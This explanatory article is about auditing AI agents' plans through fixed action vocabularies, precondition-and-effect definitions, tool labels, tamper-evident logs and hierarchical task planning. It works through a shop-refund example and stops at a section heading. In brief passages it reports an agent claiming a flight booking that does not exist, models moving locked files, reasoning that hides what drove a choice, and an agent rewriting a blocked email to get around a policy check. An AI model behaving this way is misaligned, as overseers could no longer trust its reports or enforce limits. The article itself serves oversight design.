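# Auditing the plans of AI agents through fixed sets of reviewable actions

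## What an agent's plan is, and why people want to review it

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, such as calls to software tools, and reading their results. Agents now edit code, move files, send messages and make payments, often for long stretches without anyone watching each step. Plan review is one way for people to keep control of this work. The agent writes out what it intends to do, and a person approves, corrects or rejects the whole plan before any of it runs. In the strictest version, the plan is an ordered list of actions from a known set, and after the run someone can compare that list with the record of what the agent did.

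### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, lists four parts of an agent: the model, the tools it can use, the environment it runs in, and a "harness", meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model.

The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a tool's name and some arguments, for instance a search with two dates. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes its next call. This loop continues until the model finishes or stops to consult someone. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorise the expense and submit it. If the company's system flags a hotel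 bill for exceeding the nightly cap, and Claude doesn't have the figure for the cap, it may ask whether to fetch the expense policy and then update its plan. A plan can therefore change after work has begun, which matters to anyone who approved the earlier version.

Now take a shop whose payment system charged some customers twice in October. The shop asks an agent to refund them and gives it six actions:

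- find charges: list the charges made between two dates
- match duplicates: pick out pairs of charges that look like one purchase
- issue refund: send the money for one charge back to the customer
- notify customer: email one customer
- write report: summarise the work for the shop
- ask a person: stop and put a question to a member of staff

Each of these is a primitive action, the smallest step a plan can name, and together they make up the agent's action vocabulary. The vocabulary is closed, meaning the agent cannot add a seventh action. Real systems can look much like this. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, sketches a customer-support task with separate tools for verifying a customer's identity, processing a refund of at most 100 and sending a confirmation.

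### Plans, trajectories and written reasoning

For the shop, the agent might propose to find all charges from 1 to 31 October, match the duplicates, ask a person about any doubtful pair, refund one charge in each confirmed pair, notify those customers and write a report. This is a plan because the agent declares it before acting. The plan cannot include the customers' names because the agent has not looked at the charges yet.

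The trajectory is the recorded sequence of actions and results in one run. Suppose the matching step finds 31 pairs, and one refund fails because the customer has closed the card. The trajectory then contains an error message and a question to staff that were not in the plan. Anthropic also distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

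Models also write reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. Anthropic's definition of a trajectory includes this text. It is a poor substitute for a plan or an explanation of what happened, because nobody has approved it, it does not bind the agent, and it may leave out whatever drove the choice. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a paper on the safety of tool calls, cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that when models use a hint to reach an answer, their reasoning mentions the hint in fewer than 20% of cases.

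The reasoning can still affect what the agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that move files, some of them locked. The researchers took reasoning that a model had written when the file was unlocked and inserted it into the same situation with the file locked. Qwen3-8B then moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104. When the researchers edited only the explicit statements about the lock, the move changed in one case. This suggests that the reasoning affected the action mostly through something other than the sentences a human reader would consider decisive.

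A decision stated in a fixed format is easier to check. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and compared their reasoning, the decision they announced and the action they took. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to announce its decision on a labelled line, its action differed from that decision in only 0.7% of cases. When software tried to extract the decision from free prose, the apparent mismatch was 26.4%, largely because the prose mentioned several options and the software picked the wrong one. The real inconsistency was between the reasoning and the announced decision. In one hand, the model put its chance of winning at 42%, restated a rule under which it should raise, and then announced a call. About a third of the errors that Wang could interpret for this model were of this kind.

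This is somewhat encouraging for plans made of named actions. But in the poker game the model announces a decision and acts on it in the same reply, whereas a plan has to hold over many steps and some unexpected events. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) also cites evidence that agents' plans, like their reasons for using a tool, may be plausible justifications that do not determine what the agents do. People therefore have to measure plan adherence, the degree to which the trajectory matches the declared plan.

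### Why people want to see the plan first

As tasks get longer, users can follow less of what an agent does. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes users moving from making each decision to overseeing an agent that makes them, with the choices that matter scattered among messages, tool results and files. For example, an agent analysing data may drop incomplete records and so change which population the result describes. The choice may be reasonable, but the user would probably want to know about it. In the refund task, the agent similarly has to decide what counts as a duplicate. Two identical charges on one day might be an error, or the customer might have bought two of the same item.

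The obvious safeguard is the permission prompt, a request to approve a single action before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic, this suits simple tasks, but when a task needs dozens of actions, the prompts become a nuisance and users sometimes stop paying attention to them. Its coding agent, Claude Code, therefore has a Plan Mode, in which the user reads, edits and approves the whole plan up front and can still step in later. Anthropic adds that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy, though it gives no figures. xAI's *Plan mode*, a documentation page for its coding agent, describes a similar feature that sends the plan to the user for review even when automatic approval is on. Training material from Anthropic describes engineers who approve a plan and then let Claude make every change without further prompts. The plan is then most of what they review before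 the work is finished.

Plans of this sort are written in the agent's own words, and how much a reader can learn from one depends on its level of detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a low-level call, while an operator who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. A closed action vocabulary is meant to give an intermediate level of detail, in a list that is short enough to read through and names a definite operation on every line.

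### Review beforehand and audit afterwards

Approving a plan before a run does not establish what happens during it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company has to find out what happened, whether it broke a policy and who or what was responsible.

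Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. Auditability means that the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, however well its model behaves, and that one field missing from the log can make a whole class of rules impossible to check.

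Approvals belong in that log too. In a variation on the email case, a policy check blocks the agent's first email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, the auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the policy.

Nian and colleagues sort the available mechanisms by when they operate. Before deployment, engineers can inspect code and settings but have no behaviour to look at. During a run, software can intercept, block and record actions. Afterwards, auditors work from whatever evidence survives. Plan review fits between the first two, since the agent is already in service but the run has not started. The reviewer can still prevent a mistaken refund but has only the agent's intentions to go on, while the auditor has a record of what happened but sees it after the money has left the account. An approved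 plan also gives the auditor something more specific than general policy to compare the trajectory with.

Recording tool calls need not slow the agent down much. The paper reports on Aegis, a gate that added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Aegis intercepts each call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed entry in the log. Members of the same research group built Aegis, and they have not yet demonstrated a complete audit on a deployed system.

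### Where the idea comes from

The idea of supervising an AI system's steps rather than its goals or results is older than today's agents. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, imagines an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Nobody has to write down a goal for Arthur. Christiano expected that if Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do mediocre work, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal might work against its users and hide that it was doing so.

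Christiano argues that if Hugh is coherent, a series of steps that Hugh rates highly leads to overall behaviour Hugh would approve of. He also accepts that an agent built from approval-directed parts may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and he considers this a benefit. He leaves open, among other questions, whether such agents can learn approval from examples or need a vocabulary they share with their programmers. Plan review differs greatly from this setup, because Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical and assume hours of thought and any number of assistants, while the shop has a member of staff with a few minutes to spare.

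Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) turned the preference for steps into a general position in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, written for Ought, the research organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, a system follows a breakdown of the task that humans can understand, and people supervise each step of its reasoning. At the other, developers optimise the whole system for good final results. Their model for the first approach is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well, rather than because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

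Ought gives two reasons to supervise a system's process rather than its results. Some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, do not produce results soon enough to learn from. And a capable system trained on a measure of results will eventually find ways to score well without doing what people wanted. Ought considers it hard to break a long task into short ones that each make sense independently. It also concedes that developers can almost always improve a given metric by training the whole system end to end, but that nobody can then interpret the parts separately.

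Most of this concerns how to train a system. OpenAI tested the idea on mathematics and reported in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* that feedback on each step of a solution produced a more reliable model for scoring solutions than feedback on final results did. OpenAI did not know how broadly the finding would apply beyond mathematics. Plan review applies the same preference for judging steps over judging results to a single piece of work by an agent that has already been trained.

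Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* comes closest to describing plan review. Drexler objects to picturing advanced AI as one agent that plans in private and then acts. In an "open agency", generative models propose a variety of plans, other systems criticise and compare them to help people choose, and separate agents carry out the chosen actions within set budgets and schedules. The plans must exist outside any one model, in a form that these agents can execute, and Drexler expects, with some caveats, that people will be able to read them too. A poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Drexler has large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and accepts that a single agent may do well on narrow tasks.

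### The case for plan review

The argument for approving an agent's plan as a list of known actions needs five premises.

1. The reviewer understands each action. Someone at the shop who sees "issue refund" knows that money will leave the shop's account and go back to a customer.
2. The breakdown shows how the steps serve the goal. The reader can tell from the list why matching comes before refunding.
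3. Approving the steps amounts to approving the whole. If every line is acceptable, so is what the lines add up to, much as Christiano argues for a coherent overseer.
4. Reviewers find faults. If the plan stops searching at 30 October, or refunds both charges in a pair, the person reading it notices.
5. The agent does what the reviewer approved. It refunds one charge in each confirmed pair and nothing else, and it returns to the reviewer if it has to depart from the plan.

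All of them also depend on the vocabulary covering the task. Coverage is the share of the tasks an agent receives that its action vocabulary can express. The shop's six actions are enough for an ordinary double charge. But suppose a customer has already disputed the second charge and got the money back from the bank. A refund would pay that customer twice, and none of the six actions lets the agent look up a dispute. The agent can still ask a person, but if many of the October cases are like this one, the staff will do most of the work.

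## What makes an action reviewable

Plan review depends on the reader understanding each action in the plan. A familiar name helps, but someone who reads "issue refund" still doesn't know whether the agent can refund the same charge twice, send back more than the customer paid, or recover the money after a mistake. The designer of the vocabulary therefore has to write down what each action requires and what it changes. Researchers in robot planning developed a way to do this more than fifty years ago.

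### Preconditions and effects

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The program keeps a model of the world, made up of facts such as "the robot is at a" and "box B is at b". Each action has a name, some parameters and three further parts:

- the precondition: what must be true before the action can run
- the delete list: the facts that may stop being true when it runs
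- the add list: the facts that become true

Their example push(k, m, n) moves object k from place m to place n. Its precondition is that the robot and the object are both at m. The action deletes those two facts and adds that the robot and the object are both at n.

In the original program, the facts can be any formulas of first-order logic, and a theorem prover works out whether the precondition follows from them. In the simpler version that UT Austin's *Planning* teaches, a state is a set of plain facts. An action a can run in state s if s contains every fact in its precondition, and the next state is

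s′ = (s − Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

An action removes the facts on its delete list, adds the facts on its add list and leaves everything else unchanged. The last part matters most to a reviewer, who can assume that nothing outside the two lists has changed.

A reader can check a whole plan this way. Suppose the robot is at a, box B is at b, box C is at c, and the goal is to have both boxes at a. The robot can go from a to b, push B to a, go from a to c and push C to a. If the planner leaves out the third step, the reader can see from the written plan, before the robot moves, that it will still be at a when the last action requires it to be at c.

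The shop's refund action looks like this in the same form:

- name and parameters: issue refund(customer, charge, amount)
- precondition: the customer paid this amount in this charge, the charge is a confirmed duplicate, the shop still holds the money, and the customer's card is open
- delete list: the shop holds the money for this charge
- add list: the shop has refunded this amount for this charge

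Say a customer named Ana paid £40 twice, in charges 118 and 119, and the matching step confirmed 119 as the duplicate. The refund removes the fact that the shop holds the money for 119 and adds the fact that it has refunded £40. If the plan repeats this refund later, the second refund's precondition fails because the shop no longer holds the money.

The lists above describe a model of the action. Fikes and Nilsson warn readers not to confuse the operator, which the planner applies to its model, with the action routine, the program that moves the robot. A reviewer reads the operator, so they could miss effects that it leaves out. For example, the payment company's software might also deduct a fee or send Ana an automatic email. The facts in the model can also be wrong. If Ana has already recovered her £40 through her bank but the shop's records don't show it, the precondition still holds in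 the model.

### Reversibility, cost and the people affected

A planning program only has to check whether a series of actions reaches the goal. A person deciding whether to allow those actions also needs to know how much harm a mistake would do, which STRIPS does not represent.

A reviewer can partly work out from the lists whether an action is reversible. An action is reversible if other actions in the vocabulary would restore the earlier facts. For example, the robot can push a box back to where it was. The shop's agent cannot unsend an email. It also cannot undo a refund, because it has no action that takes money from a customer, so a member of staff would have to write to Ana and ask for the money back.

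A cost limit is easier to fit into the existing form, because a designer can add it as one more precondition. The refund tool in Anthropic's customer-support example, for instance, had a maximum of 100. But such a cap applies to each refund separately, so two permitted refunds can together exceed a budget.

The definition should also name whoever the action affects. In STRIPS, Ana's money and the position of a box are both just facts. If every refund and every email names the customer, a reviewer with little time can start with the actions that affect people outside the shop and skim those that only read the shop's records.

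### Vocabulary, permissions and logs

An action vocabulary is different from a list of permissions. The vocabulary determines which actions a plan can contain and what each one means, while a permission list determines which of those actions a particular agent may take. The shop could suspend refunds for a week without changing what "issue refund" means, and the agent could still write a plan that includes refunds for staff to carry out.

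A log format determines which details about an action are kept after the run. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries a database, where the log records the call but not the query or the data that came back. In their terms, the action is covered but not recoverable. Even if the vocabulary defines the action well, the auditor cannot find out what the agent asked for or what it received.

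### Typed schemas in the Model Context Protocol

Most agents today get their actions as software tools rather than as STRIPS definitions. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for offering these tools. A server provides them, and a client, the application in which the model runs, calls them. Under the standard's *Tools* section (2026), each tool has a name, an input schema that lists the parameters and their types, and usually a description in ordinary language. A weather tool, for instance, requires one text parameter containing a city name or zip code. An optional output schema describes the result in the same way, here a number for the temperature and text for the conditions.

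Servers must validate a tool's inputs, so a call with a missing or badly typed argument should fail before it does any harm. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) also lets tool authors use any keyword from the current version of JSON Schema, the language in which they describe those inputs. A refund tool's schema can require a charge number and cap the amount at 100.

A tool's schema supplies the name and parameters of a STRIPS definition but not the preconditions or effects. Those appear in the tool's description or in an error message, if they appear at all. In one example from the Model Context Protocol, a tool rejects a departure date because the date must be in the future. The agent discovers this precondition by making the call, and someone who read the plan beforehand may never have seen it.

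The list of tools may not be closed either. A server may show different tools to callers with different permissions, so that the vocabulary also serves as the permission list, and it may change the list over time. Someone who approves a plan therefore needs the shop to freeze the tool definitions until the plan has run.

### Why labels are only hints

The protocol has four optional labels, called annotations, that describe a tool's effects in broad terms. Clients should assume the more dangerous value when a label is missing. The table applies these labels to the refund action.

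| Label | Meaning when true | Default | Value for "issue refund" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, rather than only add | True | Debatable |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | True only if the tool refuses a second refund |
| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with outside parties | True | True |

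The second row is debatable. A refund only adds an entry to the accounts, so an author could honestly label it non-destructive even though the shop can't get the money back. A post on an unofficial blog about the Model Context Protocol (2026) discusses a separate label for reversibility, which would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently. The protocol's official schema has no field for reversibility, cost or the people affected.

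A more basic problem is that the tool's author supplies the labels and nobody checks them. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project points out that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. Clients must therefore treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the project first discussed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. The project compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

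Relying on a tool's labels works reasonably well for a company that runs both the server and the client. It can let tools labeled read-only run without a prompt and ask for confirmation before running those labeled destructive. For a firm guarantee, the Model Context Protocol project recommends controls that don't depend on the labels being accurate, such as blocking network access or running the tool in a sandbox, which is isolated from the rest of the system. As of March 2026, many servers left the labels out and no client displayed them in its approval prompts, so they helped reviewers less than they could have.

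### Opaque actions

The protocol's own documentation includes a tool called execute_sql, which takes a region and a query written in SQL, the standard language for databases. Both are text, so any query satisfies the schema, whether it counts October's charges or deletes them. This is an opaque action, because a free-form argument determines what it does and a reader learns little from its name.

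STRIPS suggests a practical test for whether an action is opaque, which is to try writing its precondition, add list and delete list in advance, leaving only the parameters blank. For "issue refund" this took four lines. Nobody can do it for execute_sql, because the effects depend on what the query means. A fixed label doesn't help much, since it has to cover the worst query anyone might send. An interest group at the Model Context Protocol is considering whether to add labels computed at run time, which could in principle treat a harmless query differently from a dangerous one.

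Actions vary a good deal in how they fare on this test.

**issue refund(id, amount)** is reviewable, but the designer has to cap the amount at the value of the charge that the id refers to. Otherwise the agent can request a £400 refund on a £40 charge. The agent writes the plan before it searches for charges, so the reviewer can only approve a rule for filling in the charge numbers, such as "one charge in each confirmed pair". This makes limits on the amount more important, because they apply whichever charges the agent fills in later.

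**send email(text)** is partly reviewable. The reviewer knows that it sends a message nobody can recall. It has no recipient parameter, but a designer can easily add one. The text is a harder problem because it might disclose another customer's address or promise a discount that the shop doesn't offer. Anyone could spot this by reading the email, but the email usually doesn't exist yet when the agent writes its plan. The shop would do better with a "notify customer" action that puts a charge number and an amount into a fixed message.

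**click(x, y)** is not reviewable, even though its schema allows only two whole numbers. Its effect depends on what is on the screen at that moment, and the same position may hold a "cancel" button on one page and a "confirm payment" button on the next. A reviewer reading the log can't tell what was clicked either, unless the system also saves a picture of the screen.

**run shell(command)** is the least reviewable of these actions. A shell is a text interface for controlling a computer, and one command can read, change, delete or send almost anything the agent's account can reach. The reviewer therefore has to interpret each command, much as they would the code of an agent that writes whole programs as its actions.

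The length of the list is therefore a poor guide to whether people can review plans built from it. With only three actions, "click", "type text" and "run shell", an agent can do most of what a person can do at a computer, but a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a plan that reads "run shell, run shell, click". Replacing "run shell" with "list files", "copy file" and "delete file" makes the list longer and the plans much easier to review, though the agent can no longer do everything the shell allowed.

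### What software can check before a command runs

Where an agent has to use opaque actions, software can at least inspect the argument first. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested this on 9,930 shell commands for 482 programs. One fifth were valid commands from a human-written collection. Althoubi broke the rest in one of four ways: naming a program that doesn't exist, garbling the syntax, adding an invalid long option, or adding an invalid short option.

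The checker tests whether the command is well formed, whether the program exists, and whether the program's help text lists each option. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two tests caught every malformed command and every nonexistent program, which together made up half of the errors, and never flagged a valid command. The option test caught about 92% of the invalid options and produced all 198 false alarms, each for a real option that the software had failed to extract from the help text. The whole process typically took under 3 milliseconds per command.

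When the checker gave no verdict on one ambiguous style of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors. The number of errors caught held steady partly because Althoubi's test included no invalid commands in that style.

These checks are easy to run and worth having, but they do little to make a shell command reviewable. The software has no access to the agent's intention and doesn't test whether the command is a good idea, so a well-formed command that deletes the shop's October records passes all three checks. Many of the errors the checks catch would have produced an error message anyway, so the agent could have noticed and tried again. Althoubi also assumes that the agent is mistaken rather than malicious.

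The second experiment is more relevant to how to design actions. It concerns silent failures, in which an action takes effect in the wrong place without an error message. Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files and expressed each one in several formats. Some formats identify the place to edit by its content, such as by quoting the lines to replace. Others use a position, such as "replace lines 40 to 52". Althoubi then changed the files slightly before applying the edits, as might happen if someone else had worked on them in the meantime.

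Edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files after a shift of a single line. Edits that quoted the exact text never silently corrupted a file, because they failed when the text didn't match. Even in unchanged files, 12.7% of the edits that identified a function by name changed a different function with the same name.

In the altered files, only 17.6% of the exact-match edits succeeded. Looser matching raised this to 97.7%, with 2.3% silent failures, but silent failures rose to 39% when an edit had several parts. A more careful version that required enough surrounding text and refused ambiguous matches made one silent error in 8,320 trials. Althoubi's general recommendation is to refuse when unsure, since an agent can recover more easily from a refusal than from unnoticed damage.

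In the refund task, an action can likewise identify a charge by its position or by its details. If the action is "Refund the charge in row 3" and a new payment arrives between approval and execution, row 3 may hold a different customer's charge. With "Refund charge 119, £40, to Ana", the software can confirm that the charge number, amount and customer still agree. A screen click, like a line number, depends on position, so it may also select the wrong item if something moves after approval.

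### How one missing field makes a rule uncheckable

The definition of an action also affects what an auditor can establish after the run. Nian and colleagues consider rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user". Checking a log against such a rule has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log isn't enough to tell, which they call undecidable.

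They prove (Proposition 1) that a rule is undecidable from a run's log if some field needed to check it is missing from the record of every step that could help to decide it, provided there is at least one such step. The auditor must get each needed field from at least one of those steps, which is impossible if none of their records contains it.

Suppose a member of staff must approve any refund over £50 before the shop's agent issues it. The log records the charge, amount and time of every refund. For each approval, it records the time and the answer "yes", but not which charge was approved. The auditor finds six large refunds and six approvals and cannot match them. Logging more events doesn't help if the approvals still omit the charge. The same omission prevents the auditor from checking a rule against using one approval for two refunds, or a rule that staff must look at every doubtful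 pair.

Nian and colleagues don't present this as a deep result, and it depends on a strict definition of what a rule needs. If every refund in October was under £50, a sensible auditor would conclude from the amounts alone that the shop complied, but the proposition, read literally, still makes the rule undecidable. A more reasonable definition would count only the fields needed in the particular case. The shop still has to decide what to record when it defines its actions, because no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace anywhere.

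Opaque actions cause a related problem even when the log is complete. If the agent issued its refunds through shell commands, the log could contain every command in full but have no field for the refund amount, so the auditor would have to extract it from each command. Some rules can't be checked just by comparing fields. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer.

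The auditor also has to trust the log. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest level, anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed. The three higher levels are logs that only allow new entries at the end, logs that cryptographically link each entry to the others so that a change breaks the chain, and logs with digital signatures that outsiders can verify.

### A closed set of actions with a ledger

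Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, combines a closed set of actions, a check on each one and a permanent log in a single design, Agentic Redux. It starts from an ontology, a structured description of the things, processes and rules in some field of work. From this comes a software model of the domain, which defines the facts to keep track of, the actions that agents can propose, the effect of each action, and a list of invariants, meaning statements that must always be true. Every action then goes through the same procedure:

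1. An agent sees the part of the state that its role requires and proposes an action of the defined type.
2. A central component, the meta-agent, computes the state that would result. It is the only component that can change the state, and it works through a checklist rather than asking a language model for an opinion.
3. The meta-agent tests each invariant on the resulting state.
4. If all of them hold, it adopts the new state and logs the approval. If one fails, it keeps the old state, logs the action along with the invariant that failed, and either rejects the proposal or refers it to a person.

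Sterling proves two main results about this procedure. The first is that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach, even if the agents hallucinate or an attacker controls their proposals. This is because only an approval changes the state, and the meta-agent approves an action only after testing the state it would lead to. The second is that each decision adds exactly one accurate entry to the log, nothing else adds entries, and existing entries never change. A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, and Sterling corrected errors in earlier versions.

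This improves on STRIPS in one respect, because STRIPS relies on the author to get the preconditions right. If the shop's designer forgot to require that the shop still holds the money, a STRIPS planner would allow a second refund for charge 119. Agentic Redux would reject it, as long as the state records each refund and someone has written the invariant that no charge has more than one refund.

Someone has to write the model of the domain, and the guarantee is only as good as that model. One of Sterling's applications is billing for drug tests under Arizona's AHCCCS health programme. A patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days can have three detailed tests in 90 days. After a relapse, the limit changes to one every seven days. In Sterling's example, a patient has a detailed test on 23 March, and on 26 March a quick screening test detects opioids. A second detailed test that day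 isn't covered, because the relapse has already changed the limit. If the person describing the domain had left out that change, both theorems would still be true, but the meta-agent would approve the claim and log it accurately, and the patient might get the bill.

Sterling accepts this and excludes from the proof both badly specified invariants and the accurate recording of outside events. A human expert writes the ontology, but a language model derives the invariants from it. Sterling suggests that a person check them by following a patient, for example, through every change of state and looking for changes the rules should have blocked. In the version with human oversight, a supervisor can approve a change that breaks an invariant. The log must record the decision, but the first guarantee then holds only if the supervisor's decisions preserve the invariants.

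A closed set of actions can still contain an opaque one. Agentic Redux requires the designer to specify the state that follows from each action. This is straightforward for "issue refund", but for "run shell" the designer could write little more than "a command has run". The invariants would then hold in every reachable state of the model, whatever the command had done to the shop's files.

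## How a goal is broken down into primitive actions

A reviewer can understand every action in a plan without knowing why it is there. For example, a list of actions doesn't show why the shop's agent asks staff about one refund but not another. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning keeps a record of the reasons. The planner starts with one large task and breaks it into smaller ones, following rules someone wrote in advance, until only primitive actions are left.

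### Tasks, methods and orderings

The approach dates from the 1970s. In *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, Sacerdoti (1975) pointed out that a plan doesn't have to be a single sequence of steps, even though robots usually carry it out one step at a time. Sacerdoti's planner, NOAH, stored a plan as a partial ordering, which requires some actions to come before others and leaves the order of the rest open.

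*Generating Project Networks* (Tate, 1977) built on NOAH to help people plan large projects such as building a house. In one example, the task "decorate" expands into six jobs. The builders must fasten the plaster board and pour the basement floor before they lay the finished flooring. They then finish the carpentry, and then sand and varnish the floors. They can paint at any time before the sanding.

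Tate's planner also recorded which job makes each condition true, and distinguished conditions that the task itself brings about from those that are somebody else's responsibility. Decorators, for instance, lay the floor themselves but rely on plumbers having installed the pipes. A reviewer can use this distinction to find the conditions that a plan relies on but doesn't establish, and should check those. In the refund task, the matching step establishes that a charge is a duplicate, but no step makes sure that the customer's card is open.

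By the early 1990s most practical planning systems used this kind of breakdown, but there was little theory behind it. *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) gave a formal definition of the breakdown and an algorithm proved to be sound and complete, meaning that every plan it returns is a solution and that it finds a solution if there is one.

Besides primitive actions, which have preconditions and effects as in STRIPS, an HTN planner works with:

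- compound tasks, which an agent can't carry out directly
- methods, each of which gives one permitted way to replace a compound task with smaller tasks
- ordering constraints, each of which requires one task to come before another

A task network is a set of tasks together with its ordering constraints. *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* (2019) defines it as a triple (T, ≺, α), where T is a set of labels, ≺ is a partial ordering on them, and α maps each label to a task name. Labels are needed because the same task can occur twice, as when an agent asks staff two questions. A method is a pair (c, tn) that lets the planner replace the compound task c with the network tn. The new tasks inherit c's place in the ordering, so whatever had to come before c now has to come before all of them.

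A network is a solution if the planner can reach it from the starting network by applying methods, it contains no compound tasks, and at least one order of its tasks that ≺ allows can be executed from the starting state.

### The refund task in two levels

Suppose two customers, Ana and Ben, have complained about their October charges. Ana's duplicate is charge 119, for £40. Ben paid £80 twice, in charges 130 and 131. A member of staff still has to approve any refund over £50. The agent's starting task is "settle complaints", and the designer has written four methods.

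| Compound task | Condition | Smaller tasks | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| settle complaints | None | identify duplicates, repay Ana, repay Ben, write report | Identify first and report last, with the repayments in either order |
| identify duplicates | None | find charges, match duplicates | As listed |
| repay | £50 or less | issue refund, notify customer | As listed |
| repay | Over £50 | ask a person, issue refund, notify customer | As listed |

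The planner has one method for "settle complaints", which yields four tasks. "Write report" is already primitive, so the planner expands the other three. It has a choice of methods for "repay", and the amount settles it: Ana's £40 falls under the shorter method and Ben's £80 under the longer one. One result is this sequence:

1. find charges (1 to 31 October)
2. match duplicates
3. issue refund (Ana, charge 119, £40)
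4. notify customer (Ana)
5. ask a person (may Ben have £80 back?)
6. issue refund (Ben, charge 131, £80)
7. notify customer (Ben)
8. write report

The methods do not fix the order of the repayments, so Ana's two steps and Ben's three can interleave in any of the ten ways that keep each customer's steps in order. A sensible planner might put the question about Ben at step 3, so that staff can think about it while the agent refunds Ana.

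Basic HTN planning assumes that the starting state is fully known and that actions have predictable effects. But in the shop's original task, the agent could expand "repay" only after searching for the duplicates, so the reviewer would approve the methods for repaying a customer rather than a finished list of refunds.

### Methods as a grammar

*Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2019) compares HTN planning to a formal grammar. In a simple grammar of English, one rule breaks a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, another breaks a noun phrase into an article and a noun, and so on down to single words. In an HTN, the methods are the rules, the compound tasks are the phrases and the primitive actions are the words. The methods define which plans the agent may write, just as a grammar defines which strings of words are sentences.

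A rule can refer to itself, as in a grammar. *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* gives the example of connecting a Blu-ray player to a television. One method plugs the player directly into the television, while the other goes through an intermediate device, which leaves further connections to make. These two methods cover a chain of any length. The shop could likewise write a task "repay everyone" with two methods. One applies when nobody is left to repay, and the other repays one customer and then calls "repay everyone" again.

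The methods differ from an ordinary grammar in two important ways. First, the actions must also be executable, so a plan can follow the methods and still fail at step 3 because Ana's card is closed. Second, where the methods leave tasks unordered, the actions for one task can be mixed with those for another, whereas a grammar keeps the words of each phrase together.

The comparison also shows that some rules exist only in the methods. The precondition of "issue refund" doesn't mention the £50 limit, which holds only because every permitted way to make a larger refund includes asking staff. Some planners can insert any action at any point, and the survey warns that this can undo what the methods were meant to guarantee. In its example, a planner could insert an "unplug" action that cuts off the television's signal. In the shop, if the matching step found that a third customer, Cara, had paid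 £200 twice, such a planner could add her refund without asking anyone. The designer therefore has to forbid insertion or add staff approval to the precondition of any refund over £50. The second option is safer because it also protects the shop if someone later writes a careless method.

### Four questions about a finished plan

A reviewer can ask four separate questions about a plan, and a plan may pass some of them and fail others.

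| Question | How to answer it | A plan that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can it run? | Check each precondition in turn | Ana's card is closed |
| Does it reach the goal? | Compare the final state with the goal | The plan stops after repaying Ana |
| Does it follow the permitted methods? | Derive it from the starting task | The plan leaves out step 5 |
| Is it acceptable? | Ask a person to judge | Ana really did buy two items at £40 |

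A reviewer is most likely to miss the problem in the plan without step 5. Every precondition still holds and both customers get their money back, so the reviewer has to compare the plan with the methods to find that nobody approved Ben's refund.

Following the methods doesn't guarantee reaching the goal either, since an HTN planner is designed to perform a task rather than to bring about a particular state. If the designer had forgotten "notify customer" in the method for large refunds, the agent could follow the methods exactly without ever telling Ben about the refund.

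Software can answer the first three questions if the model of the shop is accurate. Whether the plan is acceptable usually depends on something outside the model, such as what Ana meant to buy. A member of staff with a few minutes to spare can contribute most by judging that, so it makes sense to have software check the rest first.

### What software can settle, and how fast

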